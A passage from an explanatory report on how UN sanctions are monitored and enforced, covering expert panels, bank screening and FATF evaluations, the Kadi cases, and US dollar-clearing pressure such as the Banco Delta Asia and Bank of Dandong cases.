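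Nobody outside North Korea could measure that directly. The estimates multiplied the number of deliveries by the capacity of each ship and by an assumption about how full it was. 38 North's *UN Panel of Experts* (2024), an article on a website that specialises in North Korea, summarises the result in the panel's March 2024 report. North Korean tankers made 87 delivery runs to the country's ports by the end of September 2023, and imports had probably reached two or three times the annual cap. It was the sixth year in a row that North Korea had probably exceeded it. (38 North gives the cap in tons, but the Council set it in barrels, and a ton of refined fuel is roughly eight barrels.)

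Two to three times the cap is 1 to 1.5 million barrels, which would mean an average of about 11,500 to 17,200 barrels per run. These 87 runs alone would have passed the cap if they averaged more than about 5,750 barrels. A small tanker that can carry 3,000 tons holds more than 20,000 barrels, so it would have reached that average when little more than a quarter full. Fuel that countries had declared to the committee also counted toward the cap, so the average needed was even lower.

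According to 38 North, 55 member states called for action over the breach, and Russia and China blocked it. The two countries had taken the same position since 2018, when the United States first asked the committee to declare that North Korea had used up its quota. They said they needed more information about the individual transfers. Much of the imagery came from the United States and its allies, whom neither government considers neutral. Russia and China were also the main declared suppliers, and a committee finding that the cap had been broken would have required them to stop their legal sales for the rest of the year.

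The two governments' objection to the totals was reasonable. An estimate that assumes the tankers were nearly full can be almost three times as high as one that assumes they were a third full, and satellite images cannot show which is right. But the objection is much weaker against the finding that North Korea broke the cap. That finding would be wrong only if dozens of tankers had gone out for fuel and come back mostly empty, or if the count of deliveries were badly inflated. Neither government offered a competing estimate that would have let other states test these possibilities.

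### Stolen cryptocurrency

In its March 2024 report, the panel also estimated that North Korea had stolen about $3 billion in 58 suspected cyberattacks on cryptocurrency companies over about six years. It was also investigating 17 thefts in 2023 that might have brought in $750 million. 38 North concludes that theft has covered a significant part of the country's need for foreign currency.

In cryptocurrency thefts, the amounts are fairly easy to establish but the culprit is harder to identify, the reverse of the oil case. Most cryptocurrency transfers appear on a public ledger, so anyone can see how much left a company's account and where it went next. To link a theft to North Korea, investigators compare the malicious software, servers and laundering methods with those in earlier attacks. Victims, security companies and intelligence agencies hold most of that evidence. A panel of eight,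 with one or two specialists in the subject, can check whether several investigators agree, but it can seldom repeat their work, and the investigators may have started from the same clues. The panel's figure therefore needs the word "suspected".

The panel's last reports also dealt with Russian purchases of North Korean arms, which put a permanent member among the suspects.

### The murders in Kasai

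The lack of powers can be dangerous as well as frustrating for experts who work in conflict zones. In March 2017, Michael Sharp, the American coordinator of the group of experts on the Democratic Republic of the Congo, and Zaida Catalán, its Swedish humanitarian expert, travelled to the Kasai region to investigate violence between a militia and government forces. They were on their way to a meeting in a village when a group of men led them into the bush and killed them.

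A UN board of inquiry concluded that militia members had murdered them. Some observers thought this response was inadequate, and journalists reported evidence that Congolese officials had known more than they admitted. In January 2022 a Congolese military court sentenced around fifty people to death, many in their absence, and an army colonel to ten years in prison. The trial did not establish who, if anyone, had ordered the killings.

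An expert quoted by Kapoor said that panel members go to some of the most dangerous places in the world and travel in worse conditions than anyone else the UN hires. Because they are hired as consultants, the UN can more easily treat their security as their own problem. If panels avoid dangerous places, they will have to rely more on satellites and on what governments tell them.

### Do panels favour the West?

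Russia, China and several governments under sanctions have accused panels of Western bias. Some of the panels' rules were meant to prevent such bias. Experts may not take instructions from a government, every member of the committee can reject a candidate, and the accused should have a chance to reply. Russia and China had their own nationals on the North Korea panel from the beginning, so Western experts could not write its reports alone.

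Panel members did not always get the same information. In 2012 the analyst Jeffrey Lewis described how the United States had briefed the North Korea panel on its work but left out the Russian and Chinese experts. According to Kapoor, the briefings worsened an existing dispute among panel members over whether they were supposed to build cases against violators or gather information neutrally. The excluded experts might understandably have distrusted evidence from American sources after that. Kapoor also notes that experts do not have to step aside when an investigation concerns their own country.

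Panels sometimes name Western states. The Libya panel's report for October 2024 to February 2026 found Belarus, Egypt, Pakistan and two NATO members, Italy and Türkiye, in breach of the arms embargo, according to *UN Panel of Experts presents annual Libya sanctions report* (2026) from the legal news site Global Sanctions. A panel that existed to protect Western governments would be unlikely to publish that finding. The Angola panel had also accused people in Africa and Europe, and some of the European governments had complained about its methods.

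The stronger version of the charge is about which cases panels get to investigate. Governments with good intelligence services can point a panel towards their rivals' violations and keep quiet about their partners'. The panel's report may then give a distorted picture even if every allegation in it is true and has two sources. Checking the evidence more carefully would not solve this, because the missing cases never reach the panel. The permanent members also decide, through their vetoes, which conflicts have a panel, and that protects Russia and China as much as the West.

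Panels depend somewhat less on governments than they used to, because commercial satellite images and ship-tracking data have improved and panels can buy both. They still cannot buy bank records, so an expert who wants to know who paid for a cargo usually has to ask the government that supervises the bank.

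## From a UN list to a frozen account: what governments and banks must do

The governments that control the bank records panels want must also apply the sanctions. A new name has to pass from the UN to governments, then to regulators and banks, and a delay at any step gives the listed company time to empty its account.

### The change of 13 November 2026

The early steps can be quick, as a small correction to the North Korea list shows. The UN listed the Mansudae Overseas Project Group of Companies, which builds statues and monuments abroad, on 5 August 2017 for its part in sending North Korean workers to foreign building sites to earn money for the state. On Friday 13 November 2026 the 1718 Committee amended the company's entry. The UN Secretariat e-mailed governments and private subscribers about the change the following Monday afternoon, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Security Council 1718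 Sanctions Committee Updates One Entry on Its Sanctions List* (2026), which reproduces the message.

Canada said the amendment "takes effect immediately" under its regulations, according to Mr. Sanctions' *Canada implements the UN's DPRK sanctions update* (2026). Britain's Office of Financial Sanctions Implementation (OFSI), the part of the Treasury that oversees asset freezes, published its notice on Tuesday 17 November. Mr. Sanctions' *OFSI updates its Democratic People's Republic of Korea sanctions listings* (2026) reproduces the notice, which lists the changes. The only substantive one was the removal of Algeria from the countries where Mansudae had reportedly done business. The notice also cited the resolution behind the Congo committee instead of the North Korea one, and misstated the day as Thursday.

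No bank had to freeze anything new, because Mansudae had been on the list for nine years. But a new name would have gone through the same channels. If the committee had added a company that Friday, it would have had the weekend before most banks heard about the listing, and a friendly government on the committee could have warned it earlier.

### Where a UN name is binding at once

Canada's ban covers a new name as soon as the 1718 Committee adds it to the North Korea sanctions list, without any further decision in Ottawa. This is because Justice Canada's *Regulations Implementing the United Nations Resolutions* (2006) define a "designated person" as anyone the Council or the committee has designated under those sanctions. The ban applies to people who "knowingly" deal in a listed party's property, so a bank that had not yet heard of a Friday listing would probably not break the law by handling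 that party's money over the weekend.

Britain has a similar rule. A person on the UN's list automatically counts as designated under British law, so when OFSI issues its notice, it is telling firms about a duty that already exists.

The European Union copies UN names into the annexes of its own regulations and must amend them each time the UN list changes. After the 1718 Committee updated one person's details on 17 September 2024, the EU needed a new regulation, 2024/3152, to make the same correction, according to the text on the legal website Eurlexa. A delay does little harm when the change is to a passport number, but it could give a newly listed company time to move its money. Some EU members, including Malta, therefore have national laws that apply UN listings in the meantime. Malta's Sanctions Monitoring Board posted a UN change of 7 March 2024 on its website the next day.

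A disadvantage of automatic rules is that nobody in the Canadian government has to look at the evidence before a listing binds Canadian banks. The EU's extra step could serve as a check, but for years the EU copied the names from the UN list, and its courts eventually objected.

Even in Canada, only new names take effect at once. When the Council creates a new kind of restriction, the government has to write new regulations, which has sometimes been slow. Canada took 26 days to put the first North Korea resolution into its law in 2006. It took nearly eight months for the resolution of 2 March 2016, according to the Canada Gazette's *Regulations Amending the Regulations Implementing the United Nations Resolutions* (2016). The resolution of 30 November 2016, which among other things banned North Korea from selling statues abroad, took more than thirteen months, until 11 January 2018, according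 to the *Canada Gazette* of January 2018. Canada was slow even though it had plenty of lawyers and no sympathy for North Korea. It had already banned nearly all trade with North Korea on its own authority in 2011, so the delay probably let little through. In a country without such a ban, firms could have legally continued the trade until the new regulations took effect.

### What happens inside the bank

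Most banks use screening software that compares the list with the names of their customers and of the sender and recipient of each payment. Korean, Arabic and Russian names have several spellings in the Latin alphabet, so the software has to accept near matches, and most of its alerts therefore concern the wrong person. A compliance officer checks each alert by comparing the birth date, passport number or company address with those on the list.

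If the match is real, the bank blocks the account, although the listed party still owns the money. The bank then reports the freeze to the authorities (in Britain, OFSI). Canada's regulations impose duties to check for listed parties' property and to disclose it to the federal police or the intelligence service. People who merely share a listed person's name can apply to have the mistake corrected.

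The difficult cases involve names that are not on the list. The Canadian ban covers property that a listed party owns or controls "directly or indirectly", so it applies even to a front company that no committee has heard of. Screening software will not find that company unless the bank knows who owns or controls it. If the bank asks, the customer may give the name of a hired director, and in many countries no public register would show the real owner.

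North Korea has exploited weak enforcement of financial sanctions for years. In 2019 the UN's North Korea panel called these sanctions "some of the most poorly implemented and actively evaded measures" in the sanctions regime (United Nations, 2019). The panel found representatives of North Korean banks working in at least five countries "with seeming impunity". It also found that North Korea's main intelligence agency had moved money from accounts closed in the EU to accounts in Asia. A bank that closes a suspicious account but lets the customer move the balance elsewhere has not frozen the assets.

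### What governments report back

The Council also asks governments to report to the committee on what they have done. By August 2018, fewer than a third of the UN's members had done so for the December 2017 North Korea resolution. Filing a report is also weak evidence that a state has carried out the sanctions. Canada reported to the committee on the March 2016 resolution on 31 May that year, so a count of reports would have included it for almost five months before its new regulations came into force. It wrote again in January 2017 to say that the regulations were in force (Permanent Mission of Canada to the United Nations, *Note verbale dated 4 January 2017*, 2017).

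States write these reports about themselves, and the committee has no inspectors to check whether a country's banks actually screen their customers. An organisation outside the UN provides much better evidence.

### How FATF tests governments

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF) is an intergovernmental body in Paris that sets standards against money laundering and the financing of terrorism and weapons of mass destruction. The G7 countries founded it in 1989. It has about forty members, mostly large economies, and nine regional bodies apply its standards elsewhere. In all, 205 jurisdictions have committed themselves to its 40 Recommendations, according to FATF's *Consolidated assessment ratings*. The Recommendations are not a treaty, and FATF cannot fine a government for ignoring them.

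Recommendation 6, on terrorism, requires countries to freeze the assets of people on the UN's Al-Qaida, Islamic State and Taliban lists, and to be able to list other suspected terrorists themselves. In June 2026 FATF added the UN's humanitarian exemption to this standard, so that a freeze should not block food or medicine (FATF 2026).

Recommendation 7, from 2012, sets similar requirements for UN sanctions against the spread of weapons of mass destruction. It covers North Korea and, since the snapback of September 2025, Iran again. FATF announced that change in *Re-application of UN Security Council Resolutions related to Iran* (2025). Since 2020, countries and their banks have also had to assess how people might evade these measures.

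Both recommendations require a freeze "without delay", which FATF interprets as ideally within hours of the UN's decision. A delay of nearly eight months would be far too long, and even a weekend would be too long if regulators applied the definition strictly.

FATF and its regional bodies test countries through peer evaluations. Officials from other countries read the country's laws, then visit for about two weeks to question ministries, regulators and banks. They rate technical compliance, which is whether the right laws exist, from compliant to non-compliant on each recommendation. They also rate effectiveness, which is whether the system works. A "low" effectiveness rating means that the country achieves the intended result to a negligible extent or not at all, according to a guide from the Isle of Man Gambling Supervision Commission.

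The results for weapons-related sanctions are poor. FATF (2022) sampled 59 evaluations, 29 from its own members and 30 from other countries, to see how quickly countries put UN listings into effect. FATF's *Complex Proliferation Financing and Sanctions Evasion Schemes* (2025) gives ratings for all 194 jurisdictions evaluated by April 2025.

| What FATF looked at | Jurisdictions | Share |
|---|---|---|
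| Puts UN weapons-related listings into effect without delay | 59 | 34% |
| Fully compliant with Recommendation 7 | 194 | 13% |
| Partially compliant or non-compliant with it | 194 | 46% |
| High or substantial effectiveness | 194 | 16% |
| The same, FATF members only | 38 | 45% |
| The same, other countries | 156 | 10% |

These figures also show that missing laws were only part of the problem. If 89 jurisdictions had serious gaps in their law, the other 105 had laws that were at least largely adequate. Only about 32 had an effective system, so at least 70 had adequate or largely adequate laws but no effective system.

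Timing may explain part of that gap. In its 2022 analysis, FATF used updated ratings for laws but took effectiveness ratings from the original evaluation, which could be several years old. The evaluators also judge a country's system rather than the amount of money it has frozen, and a small state where North Korea has never tried to open an account may have no cases to show them. Even so, more than half of FATF's own members, which include the countries with the largest banking sectors and the most experience of sanctions, failed to reach substantial effectiveness.

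### The public lists and why banks watch them

FATF can publicly name countries but has no power to punish them. Countries on its "grey list", officially the list of jurisdictions under increased monitoring, have serious weaknesses and have promised to fix them by agreed deadlines, according to FATF's *grey list* (2026). The shorter "black list" is for countries where FATF asks others to take precautions. In October 2026 it consisted of Iran, North Korea and Myanmar. FATF wants countermeasures against Iran and North Korea and extra checks on business with Myanmar, according to Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026).

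Banks respond mainly because their own regulators read the lists. After the October 2026 meeting, the US Treasury's financial crimes bureau told American institutions to consider FATF's position when reviewing their policies. The Securities Commission of The Bahamas' *Financial Action Task Force Public Statement* (2026) encouraged firms to include grey-listing in their risk assessments, even though FATF does not ask for extra checks on grey-listed countries. A bank that ignores such advice may have to explain why at its next inspection. Following the advice makes customers from listed countries more expensive to check, so small customers may no longer be worth keeping.

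Kida and Paetzold, in a 2021 IMF working paper, estimated that grey-listing reduced a country's capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. The exact figure is uncertain because it is difficult to separate the effect of the list from the problems that put a country on it. But governments clearly care about being listed. FATF's 2022 report found that 76% of countries had satisfactory laws across its recommendations, up from 36% in 2012. FATF credits its evaluations for this, which is plausible, although it is judging its own work.

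The pressure also hurts people who have done nothing wrong. Banks may drop all their customers from a listed country, including charities and families who receive money from abroad. FATF tells countries to avoid this, and FIN-FSA, Finland's financial regulator, repeats the warning in *International cooperation*. But a bank saves money by dropping these customers and doesn't bear the resulting harm.

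The lists are also poorly targeted at enforcing UN weapons sanctions, because a country's place on them depends on its financial controls as a whole. In the evaluation round that began in 2013, failing three of six core recommendations was enough to put a country under review for the grey list. The six included Recommendation 6, on terrorism, but not Recommendation 7, on weapons sanctions, so a government with limited staff had good reason to start with terrorism.

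### Why countries fail

*Assessing the Global Response to Proliferation Financing*, by the British defence think tank RUSI, compared countries' initial ratings on terrorism and weapons sanctions, using evaluations published up to October 2021. Most countries got the same rating for both, but 34% did better on terrorism. The work is almost the same, since the UN sends a list and banks have to screen for the names, so a country that can do it for Al-Qaida has the basic skills to do it for North Korea. RUSI suggests that the 34% were less aware of their duties on weapons, or did not see proliferation as a threat.

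A missing law is probably the easiest failure to fix. During an earlier FATF campaign against terrorist financing, 27 jurisdictions expanded their laws to deal with foreign fighters. By its end, all but four of 194 jurisdictions had made terrorist financing a separate crime. Model laws exist, and one sentence like the Canadian definition is enough to make new listings binding at once.

The capacity to carry out sanctions takes longer to build. Large international banks have whole departments for sanctions, but company formation agents, lawyers and estate agents often work in small offices. In FATF's sample of 59 countries, businesses outside the financial sector had a poor or unclear understanding of weapons-related sanctions in 70% of cases. These businesses create front companies and buy property for them, so with their help a listed party may never need an account in its own name.

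Some governments do not want to act. The panel complained in its 2019 report that two North Korean business networks, Glocom and the Malaysia-Korea Partners Group, were still operating even though earlier reports had exposed them. Once a UN report has described a company, its host government can hardly claim not to know about it. The government may still give another reason for not acting, such as a law that requires stronger evidence than the panel could provide, and outsiders often cannot tell whether that is the real reason.

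Commercial interest can have the same result without any decision by senior leaders. In 2020 The Sentry, an investigative group, reported that two North Korean businessmen had started a construction company in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. They built statues for local authorities and opened a dollar account at a bank there, although the UN had banned North Korean statue sales in 2016. Neither the authorities, who got their statues, nor the bank, which got a customer, had much to gain from asking where the builders came from. FATF put the country on its grey list in 2022 for wider weaknesses in its financial controls and took it off in October 2026.

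FATF's ratings do not distinguish well between these causes. An unwilling government and a willing one with three overworked regulators can get the same "low" rating. Training would help only the second, and grey-listing works only if the government values access to foreign banks more than the trade it would have to stop.

### The Kadi cases

The opposite problem arises when a government promptly applies a UN listing to someone who may not deserve it. In October 2001, a few weeks after the September 11 attacks, the 1267 Committee listed Yassin Kadi, a Saudi businessman with assets in Europe, as an associate of Al-Qaida. The EU copied his name into its own regulation two days later. Neither the committee nor the EU showed him the evidence or gave him a hearing.

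Kadi sued in the EU's courts. In 2005 the lower court rejected his case. It held that the UN Charter takes priority over other treaties and that EU judges could not review the Security Council's decisions, except to check whether they broke the most basic rules of international law, such as the ban on torture, which bind even the Council. It found no such violation.

The European Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, overturned that decision on 3 September 2008. The regulation that froze Kadi's money was an EU act, and every EU act has to respect fundamental rights, whatever international obligation lies behind it. The court did not claim any power over the Security Council's resolution itself. Kadi did not know why he was on the list, so he could not answer the accusations, and no court could test them. The judges annulled the regulation as far as it concerned him and Al Barakaat, a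 Swedish-based foundation, but left the freeze in place for three months so that the EU could correct its procedure.

The EU then obtained a short summary of reasons from the UN committee, sent it to Kadi, read his reply and kept him on its list. He sued again and won in the lower court in 2010. In July 2013 the Court of Justice upheld that result. It ruled that when a listed person disputes the reasons, EU authorities must be able to support at least one of them with enough information or evidence. In Kadi's case they had only the UN's summary, because the governments that held the underlying intelligence had not shared it.

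The UN removed Kadi from its list in October 2012, before that final judgment. His assets had by then been frozen for eleven years, because the EU kept the freeze in place while it corrected its procedure and appealed, so winning in court was of limited use to him.

The judgments left European governments with conflicting duties. Releasing his money while he was still on the UN list would have broken EU members' duty under the Charter, but keeping it frozen without evidence would have broken EU law. Critics of the court argued that UN sanctions cannot work if every region applies its own constitution to them. This objection is serious because money can leave through the first country whose judges lift the freeze. But the Council had caused much of the difficulty by asking states to freeze people's property indefinitely without giving the owners a way to contest it, which even a government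 that respects the Council's authority can find hard to defend before its own judges.

### The Ombudsperson

The Council had already made some changes under pressure from lawsuits and several European governments. In 2006 it created the focal point for removal requests, and in June 2008 it required the committee to publish summaries of its reasons. In December 2009, fifteen months after the first Kadi judgment, it created the Ombudsperson for the 1267 list. Kimberly Prost, a Canadian lawyer and former judge, started work as the first Ombudsperson in 2010.

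After gathering information for several months, the Ombudsperson discusses it with the person seeking removal from the list, often face to face. The Ombudsperson assesses whether there is now a reasonable and credible basis for the listing, so someone who has left Al-Qaida can succeed even if the original listing was correct. At first the Ombudsperson could only present the arguments to the committee. In 2011 the Council changed the rules so that a single member's objection can no longer block a removal the Ombudsperson recommends. Kadi was removed through this procedure, as were most of the people and entities whose petitions were completed in the office's first decade.

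This was a large improvement, but the Ombudsperson is not a court and cannot compel a government to hand over secret evidence. The Council can also still overrule the office's recommendations. Daniel Kipfer Fasciati, a Swiss judge who held the post from 2018, resigned in 2021 over the office's lack of institutional independence. Like the panels' experts, he worked on a consultant's contract. The Court of Justice knew about the new procedure when it decided Kadi's second case in 2013, and still concluded that the UN did not offer effective judicial protection.

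People on the other lists cannot use the Ombudsperson. Khalaf Al-Dulimi, an Iraqi whom the UN had listed as a former official of Saddam Hussein's government, challenged the confiscation of his assets in Switzerland. In 2016 the European Court of Human Rights ruled that Switzerland had violated his right to a court, because Swiss judges had refused to examine whether the listing was arbitrary. In 2024 the Council gave the focal point a larger role in gathering information about delisting requests, but still required consensus to remove a name.

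## Why the financial force behind UN sanctions is largely American

FATF's evaluations suggest that in most countries a bank that overlooks a UN weapons listing has little to fear from its own regulator. It may have much more to fear from the United States, even if it has no office there, because it probably makes payments in dollars.

### How a dollar payment passes through New York

Suppose a trading company in Malaysia buys pumps from a manufacturer in Turkey, and they agree on a price in dollars.

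1. The trading company tells its bank in Kuala Lumpur to pay. That bank has no account at the manufacturer's bank in Istanbul, so it cannot send the money directly.
2. Each of the two banks keeps a dollar account at a large bank in New York. Bankers call this a correspondent account.
3. In New York, one correspondent bank takes the money out of the Malaysian bank's account, and the other adds it to the Turkish bank's account.
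4. The Turkish bank credits the manufacturer.

The third step is dollar clearing. The pumps never enter the United States, but the payment depends on two banks that have to obey American law. If either company is subject to an American asset freeze, those banks must stop the payment.

This gives Washington several ways to put pressure on a foreign bank. The most drastic is to close its New York account. Under Section 311 of the USA PATRIOT Act, passed after the September 11 attacks, the Treasury can forbid American banks to keep a correspondent account for a foreign bank that it finds to be a "primary money laundering concern". The Treasury needs reasonable grounds for this finding but not a judge's approval. If the bank sues, the Treasury can show classified evidence to the court without showing it to the bank.

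The targeted bank might try to route payments through another foreign bank that still has a New York account, so American banks also have to watch for that. In October 2025 the Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) imposed both requirements in the case of a Cambodian financial group (*Imposition of Special Measure Regarding Huione Group as a Foreign Financial Institution*, 2025).

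The United States can also fine banks. In 2014 BNP Paribas, France's largest bank, pleaded guilty to moving money through the United States for Sudanese, Iranian and Cuban clients, and agreed to pay nearly $9 billion. Most of the money it moved was for Sudanese clients. The UN's sanctions on Sudan covered only arms for Darfur and a few named people, so the penalty was mainly for breaking American rules.

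Secondary sanctions go further by penalising foreigners for deals with no American link. A bank that settles an Iranian oil sale in euros, for example, can lose its New York account. Few banks would give up dollar business for one Iranian customer, so the threat is often enough to deter them.

The UN cannot do any of this, because banks do not need an account with the UN. In 2013, Security Council Report suggested that the Council explore secondary sanctions of its own for repeated violations. The Council had done something similar in 2001, when it imposed sanctions on Liberia for supporting rebels in Sierra Leone, but those sanctions were also instructions to governments.

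### Banco Delta Asia, 2005 to 2007

Banco Delta Asia was the fourth-smallest commercial bank in Macau, a self-governing Chinese territory, with about 340 employees and eight branches. On 20 September 2005 the US government published FinCEN's *Finding That Banco Delta Asia SARL Is a Financial Institution of Primary ...* (2005), which accused the bank of serving North Korean state agencies and front companies for more than 20 years. It also alleged that senior staff had accepted large cash deposits that included counterfeit dollars and had agreed to put the counterfeit notes into circulation.

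FinCEN proposed closing the bank's American accounts the same day. Before the rule became final in March 2007, depositors rushed to withdraw their savings and Macau's authorities took control of the bank. The authorities froze 50 North Korean accounts worth $24 million, according to *Banco Delta Asia Ruling Complicates North Korean Nuclear Deal*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank.

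The UN had no sanctions on North Korea at the time. The Council imposed the first on 14 October 2006, five days after the country's first nuclear test and more than a year after the American finding.

The frozen money was only about 5% of the $500 million a year that North Korea earned from crime, according to an estimate FinCEN cited. North Korea probably lost more when banks elsewhere in Asia, having seen what happened in Macau, began to turn its companies away.

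The finding also disrupted diplomacy. On 19 September 2005, the day before Washington published it, North Korea had promised to give up its nuclear weapons in the Six-Party Talks with the United States, China, Russia, Japan and South Korea. It soon refused to continue the talks while its money was frozen. *Financial Sanctions & North Korea*, an article in the *Asia-Pacific Journal*, argues that hawks in Washington used the sanctions to stall the process. The American campaign against North Korean counterfeiting had begun in 2003, so the hawks did not invent the case to wreck the agreement, although Washington did choose when to publish the finding.

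By March 2007 the United States and North Korea had agreed that North Korea should get its money back. The US Treasury's *Statement by DAS Glaser on the Disposition of DPRK-Related Funds Frozen* announced that roughly $25 million would go to a North Korean account at the Bank of China in Beijing. But the Treasury had just finalized its rule against Banco Delta Asia, and the Bank of China would not take the money. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Banking Transfer Plays to North Korean Demands*, Washington could not find a bank willing to risk a money-laundering charge. Hauben's *Behind the Blacklisting of Banco Delta Asia* reports that in May the chief American negotiator, Christopher Hill, said he would not let "$26 million or $25 million" get in the way of a nuclear deal.

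Central banks eventually had to help move the money. A diplomatic note of 18 June 2007, in a leaked cable in Scoop's *Cablegate*, describes a plan to send about $23 million from Macau's monetary authority to the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, then to Russia's central bank and a commercial bank in Russia's Far East. The United States gave Russia written assurances about the transfer. The commercial bank, Dalcombank, passed the money on a week later and put the sum at $25 million (Trend, *Dalcombank transfers Macao funds to N. Korea*, 2007).

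A proposed American rule was enough to start a bank run within days, but returning the money took three months even when the US government wanted it returned. This delay makes such pressure awkward to use in negotiations, where the other side needs to believe that cooperating will end the pressure.

The bank itself waited much longer. It asked for the rule's repeal in 2007 and 2010, and sued in 2013. In September 2019 FinCEN still considered the bank's controls against money laundering inadequate. The agency withdrew the finding and the rule in August 2020 as part of a settlement, according to FinCEN's *Repeal of Special Measure Involving Banco Delta Asia (BDA)* (2020). The settlement ended the case without a court judgment, whereas Kadi had at least obtained judgments on his listing.

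### The Bank of Dandong, 2017

In November 2017 the US Treasury used Section 311 against the Bank of Dandong, a small bank in a Chinese city on the North Korean border. The Treasury's *FinCEN Further Restricts North Korea's Access to the U.S. Financial System* called the bank a conduit for illicit North Korean financial activity. FinCEN had published its finding that June, and estimated that at least 17% of customer transactions through the bank's American accounts between 2012 and 2015 involved companies that had done business with or for sanctioned North Koreans.

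This time the Security Council had acted first, ordering states in March 2016 to close North Korean bank branches and end correspondent relationships with North Korean banks. China voted for the resolution. It still objected when Washington punished a Chinese bank under American law, but it could no longer argue that dealing with North Korean banks was a private matter between the banks and their customers.

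Both banks were small, probably because the Treasury has to consider the effect on international payments and legitimate business before it closes a bank's accounts under Section 311. Few people outside Dandong would notice if its local bank could not send dollars. The United States has never cut off one of China's four largest banks. Doing so would interrupt payments for thousands of companies, many of them American or suppliers to American firms.

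The threat of being cut off from the American financial system also has little effect on a bank that does not need dollars. In July 2012 the Treasury cut off the Bank of Kunlun, owned by a Chinese state oil company, for dealing with Iranian banks. Kunlun kept handling payments for Iranian oil, since it had already lost its American access and had little other international business to protect.

### How panel findings and American sanctions feed each other

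A UN panel's evidence can lead to American sanctions, as it did in the case of the North Korean ship *Chong Chon Gang*. In July 2013 Panama found fighter jets and other weapons on the ship, which was sailing from Cuba to North Korea. The panel inspected the cargo and traced the voyage to Ocean Maritime Management, a shipping company in Pyongyang. The 1718 Committee listed the company on 28 July 2014, and two days later the US Treasury imposed its own sanctions on the company and named ships linked to it. The UN listing legally required governments to freeze the company's property, while the US sanctions meant that any bank moving the company's dollars risked losing access to banks in New York.

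Washington, in turn, gave leads to the panel, and it proposed targets to the committee. When FinCEN cut off the Bank of Dandong, it also sent American banks a description of common methods North Korea uses to evade American and UN sanctions. A bank that spots one can report it, and the report may lead to another company.

This exchange can make evidence look stronger than it is. A panel may get a lead on a company from the US government, which may then cite the panel. A compliance officer in Singapore who finds the company both in the panel's report and on an American list could mistake these for two independent findings.

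### What a UN resolution adds

A UN listing requires governments such as Kenya's and Indonesia's to act, while an American listing creates no legal duty for a Kenyan customs officer or an Indonesian harbour master. Much of what North Korea does also involves no dollar payment. It can barter coal for fuel, pay in cash or Chinese currency, or move goods between ships at sea, and stopping that takes ports and coastguards.

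A resolution can also persuade governments that do not want to look as if they are taking orders from Washington. The best example is resolution 1929 of 9 June 2010, the Council's fourth round of binding sanctions on Iran's nuclear programme. Twelve members voted for it, including Russia and China, while Brazil and Turkey voted against and Lebanon abstained. The resolution widened the arms embargo, added names to the sanctions list and created a panel of experts on Iran.

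Resolution 1929 did not ban trade in Iranian oil, because Russia and China would not have accepted that. But its preamble noted a potential connection between Iran's energy revenue and the funding of its nuclear work. The resolution also called on states to withhold financial services if they had reasonable grounds to believe that the services could contribute to that work. Governments that wanted to do more could cite both passages.

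Within three weeks Congress had passed a much tougher law, which President Obama signed on 1 July. Under that law, a foreign bank could lose its American correspondent accounts for knowingly helping anyone on the UN's Iran list, a penalty the Council had never voted for.

On 26 July the European Union went well beyond the resolution by banning new investment in Iran's oil and gas industry and requiring government approval for larger money transfers. Japan and South Korea, which bought a lot of Iranian oil, announced new restrictions in September and presented them as a response to resolution 1929. South Korea needed its alliance with the United States and might have acted anyway, but the resolution let it tell Iran and its own companies that it was meeting an international obligation.

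The pressure increased in 2012, when the EU stopped buying Iranian oil and SWIFT, the Belgian company whose messaging system most international banks use, disconnected Iranian banks under EU sanctions. Iran's oil exports roughly halved. An interim nuclear agreement followed in November 2013. *UN sanctions and peace negotiations* (Biersteker and Hudáková, 2015) says that many people credit the promise of sanctions relief with an important role in those negotiations.

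This success created problems within the Council, because Russia and China had voted for limited sanctions and then watched Washington and Brussels use them to justify much broader ones. The Targeted Sanctions Consortium's *Designing United Nations Targeted Sanctions* (2012) reports that the added measures on Iran and North Korea caused controversy among Council members and confusion about which sanctions states had to carry out. Governments that have seen this happen have a reason to reject even mild resolutions later.

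### How often UN sanctions work

The Consortium, a group of more than 50 scholars and officials, tried to measure how often UN sanctions succeed. A sanctions regime can change a lot over twenty years, so the group divided 23 regimes since 1991 into 63 episodes, each with its own combination of measures and aims. It judged the episodes against three purposes. Sanctions can coerce a target into changing its behaviour, constrain it by making a banned activity harder or more expensive, or signal that it has broken an international norm.

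The researchers scored the outcome from 1 to 5 and the UN sanctions' contribution to it from 0 to 5. They called the sanctions effective if the outcome scored at least 4 and the contribution at least 3, the score for UN sanctions that had reinforced other measures. Libya's outcome, for instance, scored 4 for coercion because the country had handed over two suspects in the 1988 Lockerbie bombing, paid compensation and renounced terrorism, though not on exactly the terms the Council had set.

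The table compares the Consortium's first results with its final ones, which the United Nations (2023) was still citing a decade later.

| Purpose | Effective, first results (56 episodes) | Effective, final results (63 episodes) |
|---|---|---|
| Coerce | 13% | 10% |
| Constrain | 42% | 28% |
| Signal | 43% | 27% |
| Average | 31% | 22% |

The seven extra episodes cannot explain the whole drop. In the first results, 24 of 56 episodes were effective at signalling, so the share would have been 38% even if all seven additions had failed. The researchers must have rescored some episodes or changed how they counted. The 2012 report warned that the data rested on thousands of "semi-subjective judgments".

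The ranking of the results is more reliable than the exact figures. In both versions, sanctions were much better at constraining a target than at coercing it to change its behavior. That is a modest result for the Council, since coercion was the main purpose of nearly 60% of its sanctions resolutions.

It is even harder to tell how much of any success is due to the UN. According to Biersteker and Hudáková, sanctions by regional organisations such as the EU or African Union ran alongside the UN's in 77% of episodes, and sanctions by individual states in 63%. Diplomacy accompanied 97% of episodes and military force 55%. *The relationship between United Nations sanctions and regional sanctions regimes* (Charron and Portela, 2016) counts only six episodes in which UN sanctions stood alone.

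Suppose the UN, the EU and the United States all freeze a government's money, and it then signs a peace agreement. The researchers might give the outcome a 5 and the UN's contribution a 3, and the case would count as a UN success even if the government had mainly feared losing access to dollars. To isolate the UN's effect, they would need to compare many similar disputes with and without American or European sanctions. Six cases are too few, and they are probably unusual, because powerful states tend to add their own sanctions where they care most about the result.

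The low success rates may also be an unfair measure of the UN, because the Council often gets difficult cases in which diplomacy has already failed and the fighting has worsened.

Comparisons with other studies have the same problem. The Peterson Institute, an American economics research centre, has a database of almost 200 cases from all kinds of senders. Biersteker and van Bergeijk report in *How and when do sanctions work?* that sanctions succeeded in about a third of them. The two projects cover different disputes and define success differently, so this does not prove that American sanctions work better than the UN's.

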